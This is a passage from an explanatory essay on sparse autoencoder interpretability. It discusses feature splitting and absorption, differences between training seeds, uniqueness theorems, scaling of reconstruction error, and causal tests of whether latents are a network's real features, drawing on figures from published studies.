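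For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the wider SAE. The wider SAE had 657 latents without a close counterpart in the narrower one, and adding them all to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. The wider SAE's other latents had to replace their counterparts, and these swaps usually reduced the number of active latents per input. By adding and swapping latents, the researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, and the error fell on average at every step.

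Narrow SAEs are therefore incomplete. A realist can accept this, since 768 latents may be too few to cover every feature. The swapped latents are a bigger problem, because some resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". In the idealized example, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. A combination of three properties would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each and would count as new, so some of the latents counted as new may also be compositions.

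Their second method, the meta-SAE, is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on activations. They trained one with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four meta-latents and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included ones for sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland.

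To test these decompositions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent and asked it to pick out that latent from five options. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini had written each description using all the latents that involved the meta-latent, including the one it later had to pick. This probably helped only a little, because each description drew on about 85 latents on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304).

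The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a narrow SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries overlap with several simpler ones, but weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" out of these parts. The meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and that portion may contain whatever is specific to Einstein. The network might also give Einstein a direction close to those of other scientists simply because he is similar to them. And the meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint, so its latents could be compositions too.

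Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units or the right SAE width for a given task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they consider the link between latents and concepts an open problem. When they used the single best latent to classify texts in eight datasets, accuracy did not rise steadily with width, and the pattern differed between datasets.

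### Splitting and absorption

The "scientist" latent that divides into individual scientists in wider SAEs is a case of feature splitting. Similarly, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. A realist could say that the wider SAE had discovered finer structure in the network, but splitting can also lower the loss when there is no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7.

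In absorption, a general latent is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent is active instead. Suppose a network has a direction w₁ for "starts with L" and a perpendicular direction w₂ for "lion". The activation for "lamp" is w₁, and the activation for "lion" is w₁ + w₂. An SAE with two latents could learn w₁ and w₂, or it could learn w₁ and the mixture (w₁ + w₂)/√2.

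| Dictionary | Penalty for "lamp" | Penalty for "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 | 2 |
| w₁ and the mixture | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reproduce both activations exactly, and the one with the mixture is sparser. A standard encoder can produce the sparser result. If the first latent's encoder row is w₁ − w₂, its value is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". Absorption needs no extra latents, unlike the combinations of colours and shapes. Chanin and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Shi and colleagues present.

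A researcher looking at the texts that most strongly activate the first latent would see only words starting with L, and would probably label it "starts with L". The label would be wrong because the latent doesn't activate on "lion", even though the network records the first letter of "lion" just as it does for "lamp". In this example there is a fact about which directions the network has, and the sparser dictionary doesn't match it.

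Absorption also tends to get worse in wider dictionaries. SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, compared widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The wider SAEs reconstructed activations better in all seven designs, but they had more absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the general latents have to reconstruct activations without the specific ones.

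### Changing only the random seed

Even if one dictionary were the sparsest, training might not find it. An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds, which set their starting weights.

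The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

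In GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Leask and colleagues had found even more overlap between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width trained with an L1 penalty, where 94 per cent of the latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Their dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider and rises with longer training.

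A realist could reply that each SAE finds a different sample of a longer list of real features. This would explain why many latents that appeared in only one SAE were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But if all SAEs drew on one fixed list, the share of latents unique to one SAE should approach zero as researchers train more of them. With nine SAEs, the share was still about 35 per cent and falling slowly. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that approaches zero, but nine runs are too few to show whether the share would level off, or at what value.

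The latents that were active most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. There may be a stable core of common latents, but they may also recur because training has more examples to learn them from. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. If they are right, one dictionary could still be better than all the others, even if training doesn't reliably find it.

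### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Before SAEs existed, mathematicians worked out when only one sparse dictionary can fit the data. Their results rely on the spark condition, which requires that no two different combinations of at most k dictionary directions produce the same activation. The earlier dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meets the condition for k = 1, because no two of the directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2, because the activation (1.28, 1.54) equals 1.28 times the first direction plus 1.54 times the second, and also 0.125 times the first plus 1.925 times the third.

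Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply a uniqueness theorem to SAEs in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Suppose that two dictionaries of the same width meet the spark condition, and that both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations using at most k latents per activation. Then they are the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of their directions. This holds even if there are more directions than dimensions, so it is the strongest support for the realist's reply.

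However, the theorem compares only dictionaries with the same width and k, both of which researchers choose. The dictionary of colours and shapes has six latents and k = 2, and the dictionary of combinations has nine and k = 1, so the theorem doesn't determine which is right. SAEs also never reproduce a language model's activations exactly.

The theorem requires a very large amount of varied data. It guarantees a unique answer given a suitable set of k × N² activations, where N is the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. This is 3 × 560² = 940,800 activations for 16 latents and k = 3, and a number with about 195 digits for 4,096 latents and k = 40. That many activations are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues recovered 16 known directions almost perfectly from 50,000 examples.

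A more serious problem is that real data may lack the right kind of variety. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that two SAEs with low reconstruction error must nearly agree if several conditions hold, two of which concern the data:

- **Overlap:** for each latent, there are pairs of inputs that have that latent in common and no other.
- **Strength:** the strengths of the active latents vary enough independently of one another.

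"Lion" violates the first condition, because any two inputs that share it also share "starts with L". Specific terms that imply general ones are very common in language. Colours and shapes violate the second condition if they always have the same strength. If a faint blue could occur with a strong square, a single latent for "blue square" would no longer reproduce every blue square. The examples therefore don't contradict the theorems, but they show how ordinary data can violate their assumptions.

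Uniqueness also depends on whether the network stores its variables linearly. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks trained to assign labels that depend on a compressed mixture of sparse variables. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the mixture, the best solution keeps the mixture in linear form, and a sparse method can recover the original variables, provided the mixture meets a spark condition. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and recovery is no longer guaranteed. Language models might be in the second situation, since GPT-2 Small predicts the next token from about 50,000 options using 768-dimensional activations.

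An SAE may miss the true directions even when they are known and the dictionary has the right width. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the directions. TopK SAEs found 99.9 per cent of them, while Matryoshka SAEs, which had resisted absorption best, found 0.03 per cent.

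### SAEs designed to agree

Song and colleagues want researchers to report how consistent an SAE is across training runs. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the cosine similarity of each pair's directions, ignoring sign. In a test with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against them, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. On activations from a language model, two TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 against each other, and the latents' descriptions were more similar when agreement was higher.

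They present this as an answer to Paulo and Belrose's pessimism, but the two results measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that 70 per cent of latents match almost perfectly, at 0.97, and the other 30 per cent match poorly, at 0.40. The studies also conflict about which design is more stable, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than those with an L1 penalty. Differences in width and training may explain the conflict. Nelson and colleagues found that stability depended heavily on the details of training.

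Nelson and colleagues also point out that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still represent an input differently. For example, two encoders with the same three directions could activate different pairs for the activation (1.28, 1.54). The researchers therefore also measured the overlap between the active latents, and they made three changes to the TopK design. They allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can cover two opposite directions. They added a penalty that pushes directions used together towards right angles, and they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output in five steps.

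The table shows average agreement between runs, with each change added to the previous ones. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data consisted of sparse sums of 4,096 random directions.

| SAE design | Directions, synthetic data | Overlap, synthetic data | Directions, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
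| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the added penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full design was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but the least stable of the four on Pythia. Each SAE had 40 active latents per input, so an overlap of 0.38 means that two runs shared about 22 of them. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the training process, since the full design also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, whereas the synthetic data were constructed that way. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first would leave the realist's argument intact.

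### Whether a stable answer is the right one

Even if an SAE returned the same dictionary on every run, researchers would still have to show that its latents were the network's own units. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, also gives a repeatable answer. If "car" and "cat" lie at right angles, vary equally and occur together slightly more often than chance, it returns their sum and difference every time, rather than the two separate directions. A nine-latent SAE for coloured shapes could likewise return the same nine combinations of colour and shape on every run.

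SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose say that Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect this is why another group found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

Song and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues make the more modest claim that consistency is a prerequisite for finding the true features. Nelson and colleagues add that two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms cannot both be right. This is true if the mechanisms conflict, but a coarse and a fine description can both be accurate. Instability is therefore strong evidence against treating any one SAE as the complete list of features, and weaker evidence that the network has no such list. Stability also did not predict usefulness. The most stable design on Pythia came last on three of four practical tests, although the differences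 were small.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose that the latents of a good dictionary should form a set of "atomic interpretable units". This requires five things: no two latents duplicate each other, together they cover all the relevant concepts, each has one meaning, none is permanently inactive, and only a few are active on any input. The first four describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Zhang and Wang justify the fifth on the grounds that nobody could follow an explanation with a thousand terms. This is a sensible reason to want sparsity, but it concerns what readers need and is not evidence about the network.

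The one-to-one match also requires a layer to have a right number of concepts, which Zhang and Wang call n_ideal. They accept that whether a latent has one meaning depends on the chosen level of detail. Their framework therefore describes a good dictionary for a given level of detail, but it does not specify the level.

Zhang and Wang also measured each latent's share of the total activity on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8 per cent of that activity, and in some SAEs for more than 30 per cent. The latents with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate others. Sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activity in a few latents, a pattern that held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and design in GPT-2. They ask whether a stronger sparsity constraint separates activations into finer units or mostly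 suppresses the weaker latents.

Some of the differences between runs may be only in the choice of axes. Shi and colleagues report that, in some studies, different runs recovered the same subspaces but different directions within them. A plane of activations could then be a property of the network, while the two latents an SAE uses to describe it depend on the random seed.

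## What unexplained reconstruction error shows

A realist might treat an SAE's reconstruction error as a measure of how much is left to find. If each new latent captures another feature, the error should shrink towards zero as the dictionary approaches a full list of features. This assumes that a small error means little important is missing, and that whatever is missing is the same kind of thing the dictionary already contains.

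### Measures of error

The simplest measure is the squared error from the SAE's training loss, averaged over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so an error of 2 could be large in one model and negligible in another. Researchers therefore often divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. If guessing the average gives an error of 50 and the SAE has an error of 5, the fraction is 0.1.

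Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. The model's loss, which is lower when it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next, usually rises. They compare this rise with the damage from ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros or with the average activation:

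loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0, but rises to 3.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 8.8/9, or 98 per cent, of the loss added by the zeros. If the average activation is used instead of zeros and gives a loss of 7, the same SAE recovers 3.8/4, or 95 per cent. In both cases, the SAE raises the loss by 0.2, which means that the model typically gives the correct word about 18 per cent less probability.

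A model can therefore lose much of its ability even when the SAE's score is high. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

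### Small variance, large effect

The share of variance an SAE explains may not indicate how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation has two entries, a with a variance of 99 and b with a variance of 1, and later layers read only b. An SAE that reproduces only a explains 99 per cent of the variance but recovers none of the loss, while one that reproduces only b recovers all of the loss despite explaining 1 per cent of the variance.

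Shi and colleagues describe a less extreme case from a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues. Gurnee's team built a set of directions from the sensitivity of a model's outputs to its activations. They then split the vectors for particular concepts into a sparse sum of these directions and a remainder. The sparse part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they asked the model for an item from a category and replaced the sparse part of one concept's vector with that of another, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder instead had this effect in 5 per cent.

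The researchers chose the directions for their influence on the output, so some imbalance was to be expected. They used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. The experiment shows that an unexplained 6 per cent could matter a great deal, but it did not test whether SAEs omit the influential part.

An SAE can also use many latents for a direction that has little effect on the network's output. In work by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues discuss, one SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one point in a network. Changing the activation along this direction affected the output only at the first position in the text. An SAE trained to preserve the network's outputs used only two latents for the same direction.

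### Eight dictionaries for GPT-2

The table gives the errors that Leask and colleagues published for their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, along with loss recovered, measured relative to the average activation. The last two columns come from simple curves fitted to the squared errors for illustration. If d is the number of doublings from 768, the first curve is 0.9 + 1.78 × 0.75^d and the second is 2.74 / (1 + 0.362d)^0.7.

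| Latents | L0 | Loss recovered | Squared error | Curve that levels off at 0.9 | Curve that falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 87.6% | 2.72 | 2.68 | 2.74 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 91.5% | 2.22 | 2.24 | 2.21 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 93.7% | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 94.9% | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 95.8% | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 96.3% | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
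| 49,152 | 42.4 | 96.7% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 97.0% | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The first doubling reduced the squared error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. This slowdown doesn't show that the error is approaching a limit, because both curves fit the data to within 0.04. They would barely differ after one more doubling, at 1.08 and 1.06. The gap would become obvious only at around 100 million latents, with predictions of 0.91 and 0.69.

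The eight SAEs differ in L0 as well as width. L0 rose from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings of width, so some of the early improvement may come from using more latents per input. Each SAE was trained on the same 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE for GPT-2 needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the 0.6th power of its width. On that estimate, the widest SAE here needed about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest. If 300 million was too few for the widest SAE, the curve flattens partly because of insufficient training.

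### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues looked for a general formula. They trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted the fraction of variance unexplained with a power law plus a constant. For 128 active latents, their formula works out at roughly

error ≈ 2.14 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18

where n is the number of latents. This gives 0.28 for a million latents and 0.23 for 16 million, but never less than 0.18. The constant made the fit substantially better, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that activations might contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

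A test with pure noise supports this suggestion. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2's activations. The error fell as a power of the SAE's width, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the width removed about 3 per cent of the error on noise and 16 per cent on activations. A mixture of the two would produce an error curve that falls quickly at first and then almost stops falling.

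In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) also fitted a constant, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. (This is Logan Smith, not the critic of the strong feature hypothesis.) With about 60 active latents, their constant was 0.186. The formula for GPT-4 gives 0.19 at the same sparsity, but the match may be a coincidence, since the models, layers and SAE designs were different.

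Neither constant can be a true limit. With enough latents, an SAE could have a separate latent for almost every direction and reproduce any activation with a single one. The constants describe the widths that researchers can practically train, and a curve that looks flat over that range may still be falling very slowly.

The rate also varies within a model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They measured the shape that the activations form at each layer, including its number of dimensions and how sharply it curves. These measurements predicted how quickly the error fell with width, and explained variation that layer depth could not reliably explain. In a separate experiment with 150 artificial shapes, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how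 much error remained at the largest width.

This is good evidence that the error depends on the network as well as on the SAE, but weaker evidence for the "wall" in the title. Most layers had only two widths in common, which is too few to fit a constant, so the researchers could estimate one at only a few layers. Curvature also does not necessarily leave a permanent error. If activations lie on a circle and one latent is active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave 5 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3 per cent.

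### What the error consists of

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested whether an SAE's reconstruction error does more damage than random error of the same size. He replaced GPT-2's activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. He then used KL divergence to measure how much the change affected all of the model's next-word probabilities. The reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

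SAE reconstructions are often slightly too short, but this did not explain why they did more damage than random error, since shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap remained when Gurnee changed the activation at only one position in the text. Its size varied a great deal between positions, with some reconstructions doing about as much damage as random error and others doing far more.

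Gurnee was unsure how to explain this and suggested that the random points might be a poor comparison. Suppose the model uses only 500 of 1,000 dimensions. Half of a random error's squared length would be in dimensions the model doesn't use, while an SAE's error would be almost entirely in the ones it does. If the damage is proportional to squared length, this would make the SAE's error about twice as harmful as the random one. Engels and colleagues cite two later studies that support this suggestion. The gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. SAE errors therefore seem to lie in directions the model uses, but to be no more harmful than other changes in those directions.

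One commenter on Gurnee's post thought that the original result might count in favour of SAEs, because an SAE that found the right directions but got their strengths wrong would make errors along the directions that later layers use. Gurnee found the argument sensible but replied that such errors would be consistently harmful, whereas the ones he measured varied widely.

Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear map could predict an SAE's error from the activation, fitting the map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. If the network uses directions for which the SAE has no latents, a linear map may be able to recover them, because they are still present in the activation. The map accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This figure is an average over the coordinates, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it may differ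 from the share of the total variance. The size of the error was more predictable, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance accounted for. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

At middle layers, wider SAEs had less of the predictable error, but the unpredictable part hardly changed as long as L0 stayed the same. Engels and colleagues suspected that the two parts were different in kind, and they tested this in several ways:

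- They trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable.
- They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a more careful search for the best latents. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and the unpredictable part barely moved.
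- They added each part back to the reconstruction. Both improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

The differences in the first test are small, so they only weakly suggest two kinds of error. The last test shows that the unpredictable part matters for the output, but it does not show that the SAE has missed something in the network. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the SAE wrongly activates a second latent and returns (1, 0.3). The error is then (0, −0.3). Adding this error back repairs the prediction, even though the reconstruction already contained everything in the activation. The 2025 journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calls this "introduced error".

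### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Since 2025, researchers have also measured how much influence passes through the unexplained part. An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one particular output. Its nodes are the latents active on the prompt, and its edges show how strongly one contributes to another. Where the latents don't account for part of the computation, researchers add an error node, which has no label but still affects other nodes. Error nodes make the graph match the model exactly on that prompt, so an exact match doesn't show how much the latents explain.

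Shi and colleagues summarize results by Ameisen and colleagues, who used transcoders instead of SAEs on an 18-layer model. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. Ameisen and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, with a cross-layer version whose latents can also contribute directly to later layers. Each version had 10 million latents in total.

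| | One per layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on paths that avoid every error node | 37% | 61% |
| Score for individual edges | 78% | 80% |
| Average steps in a path | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Much of the large improvement in the first row probably comes from the shorter paths. If each step has a 76 per cent chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them all 37 per cent of the time, and a path of 2.3 steps would do so 54 per cent of the time. Having fewer steps would therefore account for about 17 of the 24 percentage points, which fits the small change in the score for individual edges.

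Even in the better graphs, 39 per cent of the influence passed through at least one error node. Share of influence is a different quantity from share of variance, and neither can be converted into the other. A follow-up study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a third measure, the share of prompts on which the researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying insight, which was about a quarter of those they tried.

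Marks and colleagues found a similar dependence on error in Pythia 70M. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement task, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the explanation based on latents still relied on a part that nobody had interpreted.

### Rival explanations

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, listed several possible reasons for the error. Researchers may be training SAEs badly or allowing too few active latents, some of the signal may be dense (spread over many directions at once), or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. With the other proposals above, this gives five explanations that make different predictions:

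| Explanation | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Missing latents for rare properties | Wider dictionaries keep reducing the error, and the new latents have clear meanings |
| Dense structure | Allowing more active latents helps more than adding width |
| Curved structure | Groups of latents cover neighbouring parts of one shape, and the error falls more slowly for shapes with more dimensions |
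| Training flaws | Better training reduces the error at the same width and L0 |
| Noise | Extra width hardly helps, and removing the unexplained part hardly affects the output |

Missing latents account for some of the error, because SAE stitching found latents in wider dictionaries that improved narrower ones. But if they accounted for all of it, it would be surprising that the unpredictable part stayed constant at middle layers. Gurnee also found no relation between a token's rarity and how much damage the reconstruction did, although a common token can still have a rare property.

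Dense structure fits the finding that the unpredictable part shrinks when L0 rises. Gurnee gives the example of GPT-2, which represents a word's position in the text using about 20 dimensions. An SAE might need 20 active latents to reproduce the position alone, about half the number active at a time in Leask and colleagues' SAEs. The evidence for curved structure comes mainly from the study of Gemma's layers, in which the rate of improvement varied with the shape of the activations.

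Training flaws are part of the problem. Many latents in large SAEs are dead, meaning they no longer activate on any input. Gao and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90 per cent of latents died without measures to prevent it, and 7 per cent died in the largest SAE with those measures. If dead latents are included in an SAE's width, a curve of error against width will flatten too early. However, improving the encoder alone removed little of the error.

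Noise would explain the constants in the scaling laws. But adding the remaining error back improves the model's predictions, which would not happen if all of it were noise that the model ignores. Some of it may still be noise, and no experiment has measured how much of the error each explanation accounts for.

The share matters because the explanations have different consequences for realism. If latents are missing, the dictionary is incomplete, and more entries would fix it. If the missing structure is curved, the dictionary may be the wrong kind of description, which no number of added entries would fix. Dense structure is an intermediate case, since the network could use only directions and still activate too many at once for a sparse description. If the rest is noise, the dictionary could be complete despite a large error.

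Researchers know what to look for in a network trained on chess games. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues tested whether single latents could detect properties of the board, such as which piece is on a given square. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, while linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. The activations therefore held the information in linear form, and the latents missed it because the dictionary was incomplete or divided the board into different units, not because the structure was nonlinear.

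### Perfect reconstruction without explanation

A low error is not enough to show that a dictionary is right, either. In the extreme case, a dictionary has one latent for each activation in the training data, just as each number has its own name in Smith's Borges comparison. It reproduces those activations perfectly, but nothing in it shows that two sentences about dogs have something in common.

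Testing this dictionary on new activations would expose it, because it would reconstruct them badly. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE that would pass this test. Its latents point in every direction, so it can reproduce any activation with a single latent, yet they call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Nobody could build it in practice. If activations could point anywhere in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an SAE using one latent per activation would need more than 10^700 latents to leave at most 1 per cent of each activation's squared length unexplained. Real SAEs are far narrower, but extra width still improves their reconstructions in the same way, which makes comparisons between widths unfair. Choosing one latent from a million conveys about 20 bits of information, compared with about 10 for choosing one from a thousand, so a wider SAE can describe an activation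 more precisely even if its latents are no closer to the network's own units.

Perfect reconstruction is just as easy at the other extreme. An SAE can reproduce every GPT-2 activation exactly with only 1,536 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative direction along each of the 768 axes. Usually 768 of them are active, and they are the original coordinates.

Less artificial SAEs can also reconstruct well without recovering the true directions. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, where some encoders achieved low error by exploiting the accidental overlap between those directions.

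Reconstruction error can also stop falling long before the dictionary stabilises. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a small network trained on arithmetic, in which the error levelled off after 20 passes through the data. The similarity between dictionaries from different random seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, until it reached 0.73, about 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when computing power is limited, the error can appear to have converged while the dictionaries from two runs are hardly more similar than random ones. Stopping training when the error levels off would therefore give a good reconstruction made from directions that another run would probably not find.

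## Does causal role decide which features are real?

Sparsity and reconstruction error measure how well a dictionary describes a network's activations, but they don't measure how the network uses them. Realists can instead appeal to causal role, and say that a direction is a real feature if changing it changes the network's behaviour as we would expect from its supposed content. For example, if a direction represents whether the subject of a sentence is plural, weakening it should make a language model less sure whether to write "is" or "are", but should not change the topic.

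This standard rules out properties that a classifier can read from the activations but that the network does not use.

### Three conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a test for each of her three conditions for representation:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a classifier to predict the property from some activations and checks it on others.
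- **Use:** the network uses this information for its task. The researcher makes an activation less informative about the property, leaves everything else in it unchanged, and sees whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can get the property wrong. The researcher takes an input on which the network fails, changes the activation to indicate the correct value, and sees whether the output improves.

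The words "in the expected way" matter because an intervention can make a model's predictions worse without removing the information it targets. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, its verbs still agree with a singular subject, so the intervention has affected something else, probably tense.

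To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher blames the error on BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

It is hard to remove information about one property without changing anything else, because one activation can carry information about many properties. To choose the right verb after "the man with the children", a model needs information about which noun is the subject and whether each noun is singular. An intervention meant to remove information about number might also scramble information about which noun is the subject. The model might then give the two verb forms similar probabilities, as expected, but because it had lost track of the subject.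 Harding suggests training further classifiers to check that other properties have stayed the same, though nobody can do this for every property. She also accepts that if two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

Some of these tests depend on the researcher's decisions. Harding makes representation relative to a task, and she says that how much evidence is enough depends on our "explanatory interests". *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account should avoid making representation relative to a task, and it also drops the misrepresentation condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers that condition redundant for its own purposes. A realist can accept that researchers decide when to be convinced, since this is true in every science. Accepting that representation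 is relative to a task is a bigger concession, because a network could then have different features for different tasks.

### An ablation experiment

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". On average, the model's log probability for the correct name was about 3.3 higher than for the repeated name, which corresponds to the correct name being about 27 times as likely.

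They studied groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They described the heads' activations with three properties: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one vector for each property to the overall average gives an approximate activation. The researchers then ran two tests:

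- **Sufficiency:** they replaced the real activation with the approximate one. If the three properties are enough for the task, the model should still prefer the correct name.
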